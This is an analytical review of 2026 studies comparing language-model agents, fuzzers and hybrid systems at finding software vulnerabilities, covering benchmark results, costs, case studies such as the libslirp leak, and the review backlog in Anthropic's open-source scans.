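The teams' systems found 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language models, which could produce valid documents in complicated formats and work backwards through steps such as compression or URL encoding. Together with DARPA's total, these counts imply that the teams missed only two of the fuzzer's 34 bugs, and that neither the teams nor the fuzzer found another seven.

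The fuzzer and the teams' systems had slightly different tasks. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a planted bug, while the systems had to divide their time among as many as 55 harnesses in a project. On the other hand, 15 of the 22 extra bugs were in tasks that gave the systems a recent code change containing the bug. The organisers also deliberately made many of the C bugs easy to find, because they wanted to test repair.

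The fuzzer's score is a useful baseline for judging later results. *FuzzingBrain V2* reports that its combination of agents and fuzzing found 36 of the 40 C bugs (90%), which is a good result, but plain fuzzing had already found 75%.

### Three systems under the same limits

In June 2026 Luo and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, used part of this collection to compare their own system, Code-Augur, with two others. For each challenge, every system had a ready-made harness, four hours, 12 processor cores and at most $100 in model charges. A find counted only if an input sent through the harness made the program fail. All three systems could run the code, but they used this ability differently.

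Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly reads code. It decides when to run code, usually to check a suspected bug or to build an input that demonstrates one.

Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning entry, is a fuzzing system assisted by language models. Several fuzzers do most of the searching, along with concolic execution, which calculates from a program's conditions what input would take a different branch. The models write seeds in the right format, choose targets, and take over when a fuzzer reaches a dangerous line without making it fail.

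Code-Augur starts by writing a short description of what an attacker controls and which data must stay consistent. A model then reads the code piece by piece. If it suspects a bug, it tries to demonstrate the bug, much as Claude Code would. If it judges the code safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgment into the source as an assertion, which a fuzzer tries to break. When the fuzzer succeeds, the model decides whether the program has a bug or the assumption was too strict. In the second case, the model corrects the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.

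For simple numeric rules, Code-Augur also gives the fuzzer a measure of how close a run came to breaking the assertion. If a counter must not exceed 184, an input that raises it to 100 is closer than one that raises it to 20, so the fuzzer keeps the closer input and derives new ones from it. AFL had no such guidance toward the slice number that broke FFmpeg.

### Two checks that miss the mismatch in Little CMS

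Luo and colleagues use the planted Little CMS bug to explain what the assertions are for. In this bug, a wildcard lets two different channel counts past a guard, and a second check makes the code look even safer.

The library reads one count directly from a field in the colour profile, which an attacker may have written, and calculates the other from different fields. In the example, the first count is 13 and the second is 1.

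The second check, which comes after the guard, compares the second count with the library's internal conversion steps, and those two agree. No line compares 13 with 1, although the message the check gives when it stops the program, "Channel count doesn't match", suggests that one does. A model that trusts both checks has no reason to test a mismatch.

A fuzzer does not depend on such an assumption, but the program fails only if a single input passes the conversion's set-up and reaches the faulty loop. An assertion that the counts are equal would stop the program during the set-up, so the fuzzer would have fewer conditions to satisfy.

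The example is more useful as an explanation than as evidence. Luo and colleagues don't say which of the competition's two Little CMS bugs it is, but the description fits only the read past the end of a buffer. Zhang and colleagues list the other bug as a null-pointer error. In the benchmark, none of the three systems found the buffer bug with either of the models that Luo and colleagues tried. Code-Augur could in principle catch it, but apparently didn't within four hours.

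### Finds on planted and recent bugs

The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 39 planted vulnerabilities from AIxCC, in nine projects. The second contains 24 real bugs, also in nine projects, from public reports between February and April 2026. Luo and colleagues chose recent bugs so that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the comparison, could not have seen them in training. With that model in all three systems, the results were:

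| | Code-Augur | Atlantis | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted bugs found, of 39 | 33 | 25 | 32 |
| Other bugs in the challenge programs | 26 | 11 | 12 |
| **Total, challenge programs** | **59** | **36** | **44** |
| Recent known bugs found, of 24 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Other bugs in those programs | 50 | 20 | 26 |
| **Total, recent real bugs** | **58** | **29** | **36** |

Atlantis could not run on two of the programs in the second part, so its 9 is out of 22.

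Code-Augur has the highest totals, but its advantage comes entirely from bugs that were not known beforehand. It found 76 of these, compared with 38 for Claude Code and 31 for Atlantis. Of the bugs that were known beforehand, Code-Augur found 41 and Claude Code found 42.

All three systems also did much worse on real bugs than on planted ones. Code-Augur's success rate was 85% on planted bugs and 33% on real ones, and Claude Code's was 82% and 42%. A high score on planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs a system will find in ordinary software.

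### How two programs shape the totals

Luo and colleagues had no list of the additional bugs, so they treated two failures as the same bug if the top three locations in their crash reports matched. This rule can count one mistake several times, as can ClusterFuzz's comparison of crash locations for V8.

This may matter a great deal for gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. More than ten of its drivers copied the number of visible satellites from incoming packets without limiting it, and more than ten other functions used that number to step through an array with room for 184 satellites. One missing limit could therefore cause failures in many places.

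Four versions of gpsd account for 37 of Code-Augur's 50 additional bugs in the second part of the benchmark. The other two systems found no additional bugs in gpsd, but they depended just as heavily on assimp, a library for 3D models. It supplied 24 of Claude Code's 26 additional bugs and 19 of Atlantis's 20. Recalculating the totals for the second part without these programs gives:

| Programs included | Code-Augur | Atlantis | Claude Code |
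|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 58 | 29 | 36 |
| All except gpsd | 19 | 27 | 33 |
| All except gpsd and assimp | 15 | 7 | 9 |

The published percentages, which put Code-Augur 34% to 370% ahead, are much less certain than they look. Removing one program puts Code-Augur last, and also removing a second puts it first again. Some of its lead is probably real, because it found additional bugs in more programs than the others did.

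Mistaking distinct bugs for duplicates may also have lowered Atlantis's score on the planted bugs. Atlantis found only one of five in shadowsocks, a network tool, while the other two systems found all five. These five bugs are in a single function and differ only by line number, and Zhang and colleagues report that systems in the competition often mistook them for duplicates. If Atlantis made the same mistake here, that would explain half of the gap between it and Code-Augur on planted bugs.

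### What the assertions contributed

Of Code-Augur's 117 finds with Sonnet 4.6, 54 came from code review, 45 from broken assumptions and 18 from ordinary fuzzing. In code review, the model suspected a bug from reading the code, then ran the program to confirm it. The ordinary fuzzing finds were crashes that the fuzzer caused without breaking an assertion.

These figures don't show how many bugs Code-Augur would miss without its assertions, because Luo and colleagues credited each find to the part of the system that exposed it but did not rerun the system with that part turned off. Code review might have caught some of the 45 with the whole budget. Claude Code, which writes no such assertions, made 80 finds in total, compared with 54 from Code-Augur's own code review.

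Assertions can also expose an incomplete fix, as the gpsd case shows. Code-Augur had asserted that the number of satellites must not exceed the size of the array. After the first bug report, gpsd's developers limited the loop in one function, which stopped the sanitizer from reporting an error on that input. But the drivers were still storing counts that were too large, so the assertion would still have failed. Over the next four months, the developers added limits to the drivers too. They also discovered that one real receiver could report 230 satellites, so the array was too small and the assertion's limit was wrong.

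Luo and colleagues reconstructed this history afterwards, and the developers had not used the assertion while fixing the bugs. The case is evidence that one written rule can cover several related bugs, but not that the rule would have shortened the four months.

Imperial College London points out that the quality of an assertion depends on how well the model interprets the code. If the model gets a function's purpose wrong, it adds an assertion with the same error to the source. The fuzzer can expose an assertion that is too strict, because some harmless input will break it. An assertion that is too weak may never fail, which makes it look the same as a correct one.

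### Equal limits and unequal bills

All the systems had the same $100 limit, but they spent different amounts. With Sonnet 4.6, an average audit cost $45.41 for Code-Augur, $73.90 for Atlantis and $16.04 for Claude Code. The benchmark has 36 program versions or groups of challenges. If each of these was one audit, the cost per find was about $14 for Code-Augur, $40 for Atlantis and $7 for Claude Code.

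Claude Code therefore cost the least per find. Code-Augur made 37 more finds for roughly $1,060 more, or about $29 per additional find. Luo and colleagues did not test whether three Claude Code runs, which would cost about as much as one Code-Augur audit, would have produced as many finds.

The price depended far more on the model than on the system. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, Code-Augur made 100 finds at an average of $2.19 per audit, Atlantis made 45 at $3.20, and Claude Code made 55 at $0.30. Code-Augur with DeepSeek made more finds than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, at about a seventh of the price. Most of the finds Code-Augur lost by switching models were in the assertions, where the count fell from 45 to 30. Luo and colleagues observed that DeepSeek had trouble staying focused on the long task of writing and correcting the assertions.

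### Limits of the comparison

The benchmark counted a find only if an input made the program fail, so it did not measure false-alarm rates. An agent that raised a hundred wrong suspicions and demonstrated one bug would score the same as an agent that raised only the correct one. The requirement also excluded bugs that break a rule without making the program fail. Luo and colleagues accepted such bugs in a separate search of seven projects, where they checked each report by hand. That search uncovered 22 new vulnerabilities, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

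Luo and colleagues built Code-Augur, the system that came out ahead, and ran the other two in their standard packaged form without tuning them. That is reasonable but may not get the best from either. Atlantis in particular ran under conditions far from those it was designed for. In the AIxCC final, Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on 53 challenges, nearly $2,000 each, and a search of a whole project could take 12 hours.

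The Sonnet 4.6 results also appear to come from one run per program. Luo and colleagues repeated only the cheaper DeepSeek runs, four times each, and averaged the results. The leading systems differ by only one or two known bugs, so a second run could easily change their order.

Finally, the study did not include a plain fuzzer. Atlantis uses models throughout, and much of the effort of Code-Augur's fuzzer went to assertions, so that fuzzer's 18 finds are a poor estimate of what fuzzing alone would have found.

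### Jazzer with and without agents

*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Gondar, Team Atlanta's combination of agents and fuzzing, with the Java fuzzer Jazzer on its own. Team Atlanta tested both on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 projects. Of these, 19 were real, 20 came from AIxCC, and the team planted the other 15.

All of them involve a sink, a call that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input, such as one that runs an operating system command. Jazzer has sanitizers for these calls, so it can detect many Java vulnerabilities that never cause a memory error. To detect one, it has to reach the sink and pass it harmful input.

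Jazzer first ran on three cores for 12 hours per harness and found eight of the 54 vulnerabilities. With 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, it again found eight. In the larger run, it never reached the sink for 25 vulnerabilities, and for another 21 it reached the sink but couldn't trigger the flaw. Team Atlanta reports that half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. The lack of any gain from the extra computing is a more extreme case of the diminishing returns that Böhme measured.

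Fleischer and colleagues examined the 21 near misses. In 18 of them, triggering the flaw required a complicated format or a combination of conditions that mutation was unlikely to produce. For example, attacking a program that unpacks archives may require a valid archive containing a file name that leads outside the intended folder.

Gondar found 41 of the 54. Seven of these required both parts of the system, the agents and Jazzer. In one of the seven, in the server software Apache ZooKeeper, an agent correctly analyzed the flaw and built archives that were almost right. Jazzer would not have produced archives with that structure, but it quickly tried small variations on them until one triggered the sanitizer.

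A tester who runs an agent and a fuzzer separately and adds up their results would miss these seven. Groß's comparison on V8 measured how much two separate systems overlap, so it could not detect this kind of benefit.

### The price of fuzzing that has stopped finding bugs

Fleischer and colleagues emphasise that Gondar cost less than large-scale fuzzing, at $3,051 against $3,264. The comparison is correct but favours Gondar, because the small Jazzer run found as many bugs as the large-scale fuzzing and would have cost about $100 at the same price per core-hour. That is roughly $12 for each of Jazzer's eight bugs, compared with $74 for each of Gondar's 41.

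Fuzzing was therefore cheaper for the bugs it could find, but it missed the other 46 even with a larger budget. Gondar also cost less to run with cheaper models. With GLM-5, an open model, it found 35 vulnerabilities for $392, or about $11 each. With GPT-5 nano, it found 27 for $182.

These results cover only Java and one broad family of bugs, which Gondar was built to find. Jazzer's 15% success rate is close to the 17% that Zhang and colleagues measured for fuzzing on AIxCC's Java bugs, but far below the 75% they measured for C. The Jazzer experiment therefore doesn't show that fuzzing a C library is useless.

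Even among C and C++ libraries, whether a model or a fuzzer covers more code depends on the input. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compares OSS-Fuzz with LISA, a system in which a model writes tests, in three-hour runs. LISA's tests covered more code in most of the libraries, including cJSON, which reads a structured data format. OSS-Fuzz covered more of SQLite and the image library libpng, which both contain a lot of code for rejecting malformed input. Mutation produces many malformed inputs that reach this code, but reaching it rarely exposed the kind of bug LISA was designed to find.

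### Revelio and the cost of confirmation

Code-Augur and Gondar both rely on a fuzzer for part of the search. *Revelio*, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses no fuzzer and saves money by dividing the work between two models. The cheaper one, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads every source file and lists possible memory-safety bugs. Revelio merges duplicates and ranks the rest, and the more expensive Sonnet 4.6 then tries to build an input that triggers each of the most promising ones. Revelio reports a bug only if a sanitizer confirms it in a fresh run.

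The researchers tried it on seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $300, or $16 each, and took about an hour per project. Within about two weeks, maintainers had confirmed and fixed ten of them. The 19 exclude 16 null-pointer errors, which the researchers reported as ordinary bugs because such errors rarely matter for security.

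One of the fixed bugs had been in OpenEXR, an image library, for ten years. The code reads a length from the start of a text entry without checking that the entry is long enough to contain one. In one case, a file triggers the bug only if it passes several earlier checks and has a very long entry just before a nearly empty one. A fuzzer has to generate a file that meets all these conditions, whereas a model can detect the missing check from the source code.

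The researchers also compared Revelio with three coding agents on 100 programs, each with one known vulnerability. To save money, they told every system which file contained the vulnerability.

| | Revelio | Claude Code | Codex | Sorcar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known vulnerabilities found, of 100 | 69 | 53 | 39 | 31 |
| All confirmed vulnerabilities | 175 | 55 | 39 | 31 |
| Share of reports that were wrong | 0% | 49% | 60% | 28% |
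| Cost per confirmed vulnerability | $9.10 | $16.20 | $8.96 | $6.27 |
| Approximate total cost | $1,590 | $890 | $350 | $190 |

The last row is the cost per vulnerability multiplied by the number confirmed. Revelio's cost per vulnerability was similar to that of the other systems, but its total cost was about two to eight times as high. Some of its lead may therefore come from searching longer.

The row on wrong reports covers errors that Luo and colleagues' benchmark does not show. All four systems could run code, yet about half of Claude Code's reports failed the researchers' independent check. Revelio had 0% wrong reports because it requires a sanitizer to confirm every report. A user of Claude Code could apply the same rule to its output, but this would not recover bugs that the agent failed to demonstrate.

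*Revelio* found 69 of 100 known vulnerabilities when given the file to read, but it did not test a fuzzer with the same budget. It cites a study in which the best of 13 fuzzers found a third of the bugs in a different benchmark, and acknowledges that the two results are not directly comparable. The 100 vulnerabilities come from a collection based on OSS-Fuzz's records, so fuzzing had already exposed all of them, including the 31 that Revelio missed.

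## Vulnerabilities that cause no crash: libslirp and logic bugs

The equal-budget tests counted a bug only if an input made the program fail or set off a sanitizer. Some serious vulnerabilities do neither, such as CVE-2026-9539 in libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to a network. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, uses libslirp by default, which makes the library a target for attackers who want to break out of a virtual machine into its host computer.

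### A leak inside one buffer

Bruce Chen and Shi Weiming of the security company STAR Labs reported the bug in May 2026. Another security company, Quarkslab, was fuzzing this code at about the same time but missed the bug. Marchand (2026) explains how Quarkslab missed it in *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539*.

Libslirp allocates two 128 KiB blocks of memory for a connection, one for sending and one for receiving. It uses each block as a ring buffer, going back to the start when it reaches the end. Usually only part of the buffer holds current data. The rest may hold old data, including data from an earlier connection that used the same memory.

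TCP lets a sender mark some of its data as urgent. Libslirp checked the length of the urgent part against the size of a temporary buffer, when it should have checked it against the amount of data actually waiting. In Marchand's test, 8 bytes were waiting and libslirp tried to take 2,048. It then subtracted to work out how many were left. The result goes into a 32-bit number that can't be negative, so it wraps around:

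$$8 - 2048 = -2040 \rightarrow 2^{32} - 2040 = 4{,}294{,}965{,}256.$$

Libslirp's count of bytes to send is now more than four billion, enough to go around the ring almost 32,768 times. It sends the whole ring repeatedly, including leftover data, so an attacker can read data from other connections. The public description of the bug compares it to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read secrets from web servers' memory.

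AddressSanitizer doesn't report the leak because it detects accesses to memory outside an allocation. libslirp had allocated all 128 KiB, and several other checks in the code keep each read inside that block. The program doesn't crash either, so a fuzzer that triggers the leak records an ordinary run.

Libslirp comes with its own fuzzers, but the one for TCP fails to open connections, so it probably never reached the faulty code. Quarkslab built a fuzzer that could reach it. It saves snapshots of the program partway through a connection, then tries many different next packets from each one. According to Marchand, this fuzzer was already triggering the bug, but Quarkslab didn't notice because nothing reported an error, so more computing time would not have helped.

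### Two ways to make the leak visible

Marchand describes two remedies. The easier one is to compile libslirp with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, a tool related to AddressSanitizer that can report out-of-range arithmetic. It flags the subtraction of 2,048 from 8 as soon as it happens.

The sanitizer also flags other subtractions that wrap around. C allows unsigned integers to wrap, and network code often relies on this, as OpenBSD's did when comparing sequence numbers, so someone has to review the reports and silence the harmless ones. The method also needs the source code. It detects only the wraparound, so it would miss a similar bug that leaked old data without one.

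The other remedy is to mark for AddressSanitizer which parts of the ring are in use. AddressSanitizer keeps a map of which bytes of memory the program may access, and programmers can edit it. They would forbid access to the whole ring, allow access only to the bytes that hold current data, and forbid it again once libslirp has finished with them. Any read of leftover data would then stop the program. Marchand considers this more reliable because it doesn't depend on a side effect, but it takes more work and is easier to get wrong. The toolkit behind Quarkslab's fuzzer can make the same markings in programs without source code.

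Marchand proposed these remedies after he knew the cause of the bug. Marking the ring correctly requires someone to suspect that stale data in it is a risk, but a tester could have turned on the arithmetic checks without that suspicion, before anyone knew about the bug.

### Rules that belong to one program

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A sanitizer can enforce the general rules because they are the same everywhere. The libslirp bug falls somewhere between the two kinds, because it concerns memory but only libslirp's own bookkeeping records which bytes are current.

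Logic bugs break rules specific to a program, so no general oracle can detect them. This also affected early searches with language models. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source projects in February 2026, the company focused on memory corruption because crashes and AddressSanitizer make such bugs fairly easy to confirm.

### Four methods on 21 old logic bugs

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the study's benchmark of 21 fixed bugs, which became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one).

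One method is agentic code review, which Big Sleep uses. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove in ordinary language that the code always obeys a rule, and a gap in the argument points to a possible bug. For example, to prove that a shop's voucher works only once, the model would have to show that every path granting the discount also marks the voucher as spent. The proof would fail if the path for paying in instalments granted the discount without marking the voucher.

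The remaining methods add a conventional tool. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and collects the conditions it must meet for the program to follow a particular path. A solver then looks for a value that meets those conditions and breaks the rule. In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model writes the checks and a fuzzer generates inputs that might violate them.

The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the faulty source code without the fix. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and after the run a grader tried them on both the faulty and the repaired versions. The bug counted as found if the two versions differed in output or return value. Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one success. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow.

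| Method | Bugs found without the rule, of 21 | Bugs found with the rule, of 21 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading because the model found them while reading the source to prepare for symbolic execution, and the engine confirmed only two.

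Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best, and the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is large enough to support that. The results don't show which of the top two is better. Even if code review found the same eight bugs as the proofs plus three others, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four. *Agentic Fuzzing* offers some independent support for simpler methods. Its system, AFuzz, divides the work among four specialized agents, which can also run code. In one test, AFuzz found nine bugs starting from 100 past ones, and a single agent that planned its own work did about as well.

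A bug also counts as found if at least one of three runs found it. If code review found 11 bugs this way, between 11 and 33 of its 63 runs succeeded, or 17% to 52%.

The zero for fuzzing is weaker evidence about fuzzers that experts build by hand. In this set-up, a fuzzer misses a bug if the model writes the wrong check or if no generated input violates the right one. Supplying the rule should mostly prevent wrong checks, but fuzzing still found only one bug with it, so generating the right input was probably a serious obstacle too.

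### Knowing the rule

When the model was given the rule, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11, and the proofs found 21 instead of eight. So in most of the cases it had missed, the model could follow the code but had not worked out what the code was supposed to do. A development team that writes down its rules could therefore find many more bugs with the same model.

The improvement would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers supplied the exact rule each bug broke, an even stronger hint than Heelan's instruction to o3 to look for use-after-free bugs. A developer would have to list all of a program's rules without knowing which one the code breaks.

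Anthropic also tried code review without the rule on nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Opus 5.5 found 13, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian trade press article *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*. Some of this progress may come from memorization. When the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any code, the newer models recalled some of them, Antipov reports. Memorization affects the comparison of methods less, because all four methods used the same model.

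Like Luo and colleagues' benchmark, this one doesn't measure false alarms. The researchers also assumed that successful inputs came from correct reasoning about the rule, but with up to 1,000 attempts per run, some could have succeeded by luck.

### Confirming a bug without a crash

The grader could recognize a logic bug because it had the repaired program for comparison. No repaired program exists for a bug that is still unknown, so new findings need another form of confirmation.

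While searching old versions of their target projects, the models also found 316 bugs that were not in the benchmark. Of these, 189 (60%) were already known or fixed, which is good evidence that they were real, because other people had found them independently. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers, whose judgement will test the method better than the benchmark did.

In a separate search of current software, Anthropic found bugs that were easier to confirm because they had a visible consequence. Code review found CVE-2026-43783, a flaw in a macOS helper program that the file manager runs with full administrator rights. According to Antipov, any local user could use the flaw to take ownership of system files and gain control of the machine. It involved no memory error, so Apple's hardware memory protections would not have stopped it. Apple fixed it in macOS 26.6. Code review also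 found CVE-2026-11835 in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. This flaw let an attacker swap the firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before it was loaded. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw.

The proof method found more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel after the verifier checks that they are safe. One of the bugs, CVE-2026-98041, dated from 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. The verifier applied the rule that a certain pointer is never zero to a comparison of only its lower 32 bits, which can all be zero even when the full 64-bit address is not. It therefore approved programs that could read memory unsafely. Kernel developers have fixed this bug and are working through the others.

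A verifier suits the proof method unusually well because its main rule is clear. Every program it accepts must be safe, so a single unsafe program that it accepts proves a bug. The Rust compiler has a similar rule about memory, and Anthropic found several dozen violations of it. In one, the compiler accepts a program that uses memory after freeing it. The compiler itself runs normally, but the resulting program contains an ordinary memory error, which existing tools can detect.

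Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that the team confirmed this use-after-free with Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and checks them for memory errors. Before filing a report, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who is not a Rust expert, also showed the program to developers who knew Rust well. Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs, not as security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The Rust project already had about 178 similar issues open when the new reports arrived.

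### Fuzzers with an oracle for one program

A fuzzer can also apply the grader's method of comparing two programs that should agree to current software. The compiler for the Gleam programming language can translate the same source code into either JavaScript or Erlang. Both versions should produce the same output, so any difference points to a bug. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes a fuzzer designed around this comparison that generates random but well-formed Gleam programs.

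If the compiler misinterprets a program before it starts translating, the comparison can miss the mistake because both versions may produce the same wrong answer. The developer therefore expects each part of the language to need its own kind of test.

The same developer had first asked a language model to read past bug reports and come up with new edge cases. For $20 it found one bug, which Gleam's maintainers fixed. The developer considered this expensive and compared it to playing a slot machine. One person's experience with one prompt is weak evidence of how the two methods compare in general.

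If a program has no second implementation to compare it with, a tester can write one. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends testing a fast algorithm against a slow version that is simple enough to trust. Its example is Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. For one pattern, an old version of the library returned one letter of the text instead of all four, without reporting an error. Another programmer's general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it could not detect a wrong match.

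matklad's small fuzzer found a different bug in that version first, and then the one he was looking for. It found nothing in the latest version. He calls his own argument "very weak", because he knew exactly which bug he was after and that fuzzers could find it. The other bug is better evidence, since he had not designed the fuzzer to catch it. Neither is a vulnerability in itself, but a wrong match could become one in a program that uses patterns to block dangerous input.

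This library was already part of Google's OSS-Fuzz, where it had potentially received thousands of CPU-years of fuzzing by 2024, according to secret.club's *ring around the regex* (2024). secret.club therefore looked for better inputs and more ways to detect bugs. Without additional detection methods, the earlier fuzzing could not have revealed a wrong match that caused no failure.

Testers could also compare several regular expression libraries with each other, but the libraries interpret some patterns differently, so a difference may not be a bug. Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026) avoid this problem by checking a single library against itself, using 16 rules from the mathematics of regular expressions. For example, "cat or dog" should accept the same words as "dog or cat". A tester can apply such a rule without knowing the right answer for either pattern. In a preliminary test on PCRE, another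 widely used library, their tool reached three times as much code as existing fuzzers and found three new bugs. All three were memory-safety bugs, so the test doesn't yet show that the rules detect wrong answers.

Some programs have rules that are easier to check from the inside. A browser with site isolation handles each website in a separate process, and a central process tracks which process belongs to which site. It is hard to tell from a page's appearance whether this record is right, so Drescher and his colleagues made small changes to the browsers to make them report an error when data reaches the wrong process. With two such oracles and a fuzzer aimed at communication between sites, they found four ways to bypass site isolation in Chrome and Firefox. The fuzzer detected these security bugs without any crash.

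### Silence or unconfirmed reports

Without an oracle, a fuzzer reports nothing, even if it triggers a bug often, as Quarkslab's may have. A model can still describe what looks wrong, but someone has to check whether the description is right.

Having the model write an oracle doesn't fully solve this problem. In an earlier project, Anthropic had an agent work out rules for popular Python libraries and write tests that checked each rule on many random inputs. The agent found hundreds of possible bugs in libraries such as NumPy and Pandas. A failed test proves that the code broke the agent's rule, but the agent may have misunderstood what the library was supposed to do, so the team reviewed each finding before reporting it. The Rust search has the same bottleneck, and a batch of candidates still needs human review.

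Accepting only findings that a tool can confirm, as *Revelio* did with memory errors, would reduce this work, but a similar filter for logic bugs could discard real ones. In the symbolic execution trial in Anthropic's benchmark, the model found 13 real bugs and the engine confirmed two, so a team that trusted only the engine would have discarded the other 11.

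## From candidate to confirmed report: the open-source scans of 2026

Human review is also the slowest step in Anthropic's much larger scan of open-source software. In a Project Glasswing update on 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these, and developers had fixed 97.

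Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that the model produced, so a candidate can be a suspicion that no run has confirmed. The agents evidently ran at least some of the programs, because many of the findings Anthropic has since published have a sanitizer's error message as their title.

### The count in May and in November

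Anthropic tracks the scan on a public dashboard. The version that Anthropic (2026) posted on 2 November also covers other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
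| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories | 88 | 733 |

Of the 1,596 reports in May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 without outside review, at the maintainers' request. Only 467 reviewed findings had therefore reached a maintainer, and the 1,596 reports were not a subset of the 1,726 confirmed findings. The advisory figures for May and November aren't comparable. The May figure counts 88 fixed bugs with an advisory, while the November figure counts 733 identifiers, and one bug can have two identifiers or receive one before it has a fix.

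Accounts also differ on what the figure of 281 projects counts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives it as the number of projects scanned. The dashboard's text from that time, quoted in an Openwall mailing-list message (2026), gives it as the number of projects that had received reports.

### Why 91% need not hold for the unreviewed candidates

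Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity, so the reviewed candidates were not a random sample. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical. Candidates with these ratings made up about 92% of those reviewed, but only 27% of all candidates. Reviewers had examined roughly 150 of the 16,800 candidates with lower ratings, or less than 1%.

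A candidate might get a high rating if a sanitizer caught a dangerous write, and a low one if the agent has only a vague suspicion. In that case, the firms mostly saw findings that were easy to confirm. Echo, a security company whose analysis Help Net Security reports, also warns that the 91% may describe only the best candidates.

If a share $r$ of the 21,119 unreviewed candidates is real, the total number of real findings in May was

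$$1{,}726 + 21{,}119\,r.$$

This gives about 20,900 for $r = 0.91$, 12,300 for $r = 0.5$, and 5,900 for $r = 0.2$.

The later evidence suggests that the rate is high. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 4,500 more candidates and judged about 96% of them real, so that share did not fall as they worked through more of the list. But Anthropic was still choosing which candidates to send them, and newer models had added to the list. If the firms checked 400 candidates drawn at random, they would know the rate to within about five percentage points.

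The model's severity ratings were much less reliable than its bug detections. Of the 1,752 candidates it rated high or critical, reviewers judged 1,587 (91%) to be real but only 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical. Echo compared the model's ratings for 27 published vulnerabilities with those from maintainers and independent scorers, and found that the model's were too high for 13 and too low for one.

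One of the 13 was in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of automated tasks. The model rated the bug critical, but Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Source code often doesn't contain facts like this, which depend on how people deploy the software. A maintainer who sorts reports by the model's rating may therefore start with less serious bugs.

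### Few fixes and many duplicates

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that developers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic had not released the details needed to check its data. Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some developers fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

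The age of the reports does not fully explain why so many had no known fix. By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes had been for those reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known fix, although some have since turned out to be duplicates.

Reviewing is slow too. The firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between the two dates, while the models added about 91. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review the 31,590 candidates still waiting in November, even if the models stopped searching.

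VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a security company, counts about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of findings, or 4.4% of all candidates. But Anthropic can mark a finding as a duplicate only once it is in the ledger, so it is more useful to divide by the ledger's 7,349 entries, which gives about 22%. Agents therefore report the same bug repeatedly, as V8's fuzzer does.

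Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck instead interprets the duplicates as a sign that other people found the bugs first. Other people do sometimes find bugs before Anthropic does. VulnCheck noted in an earlier post that several fixes predated Anthropic's report, and that AISLE had reported and fixed an OpenSSL bug well before it.

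### 372 reports for one maintainer

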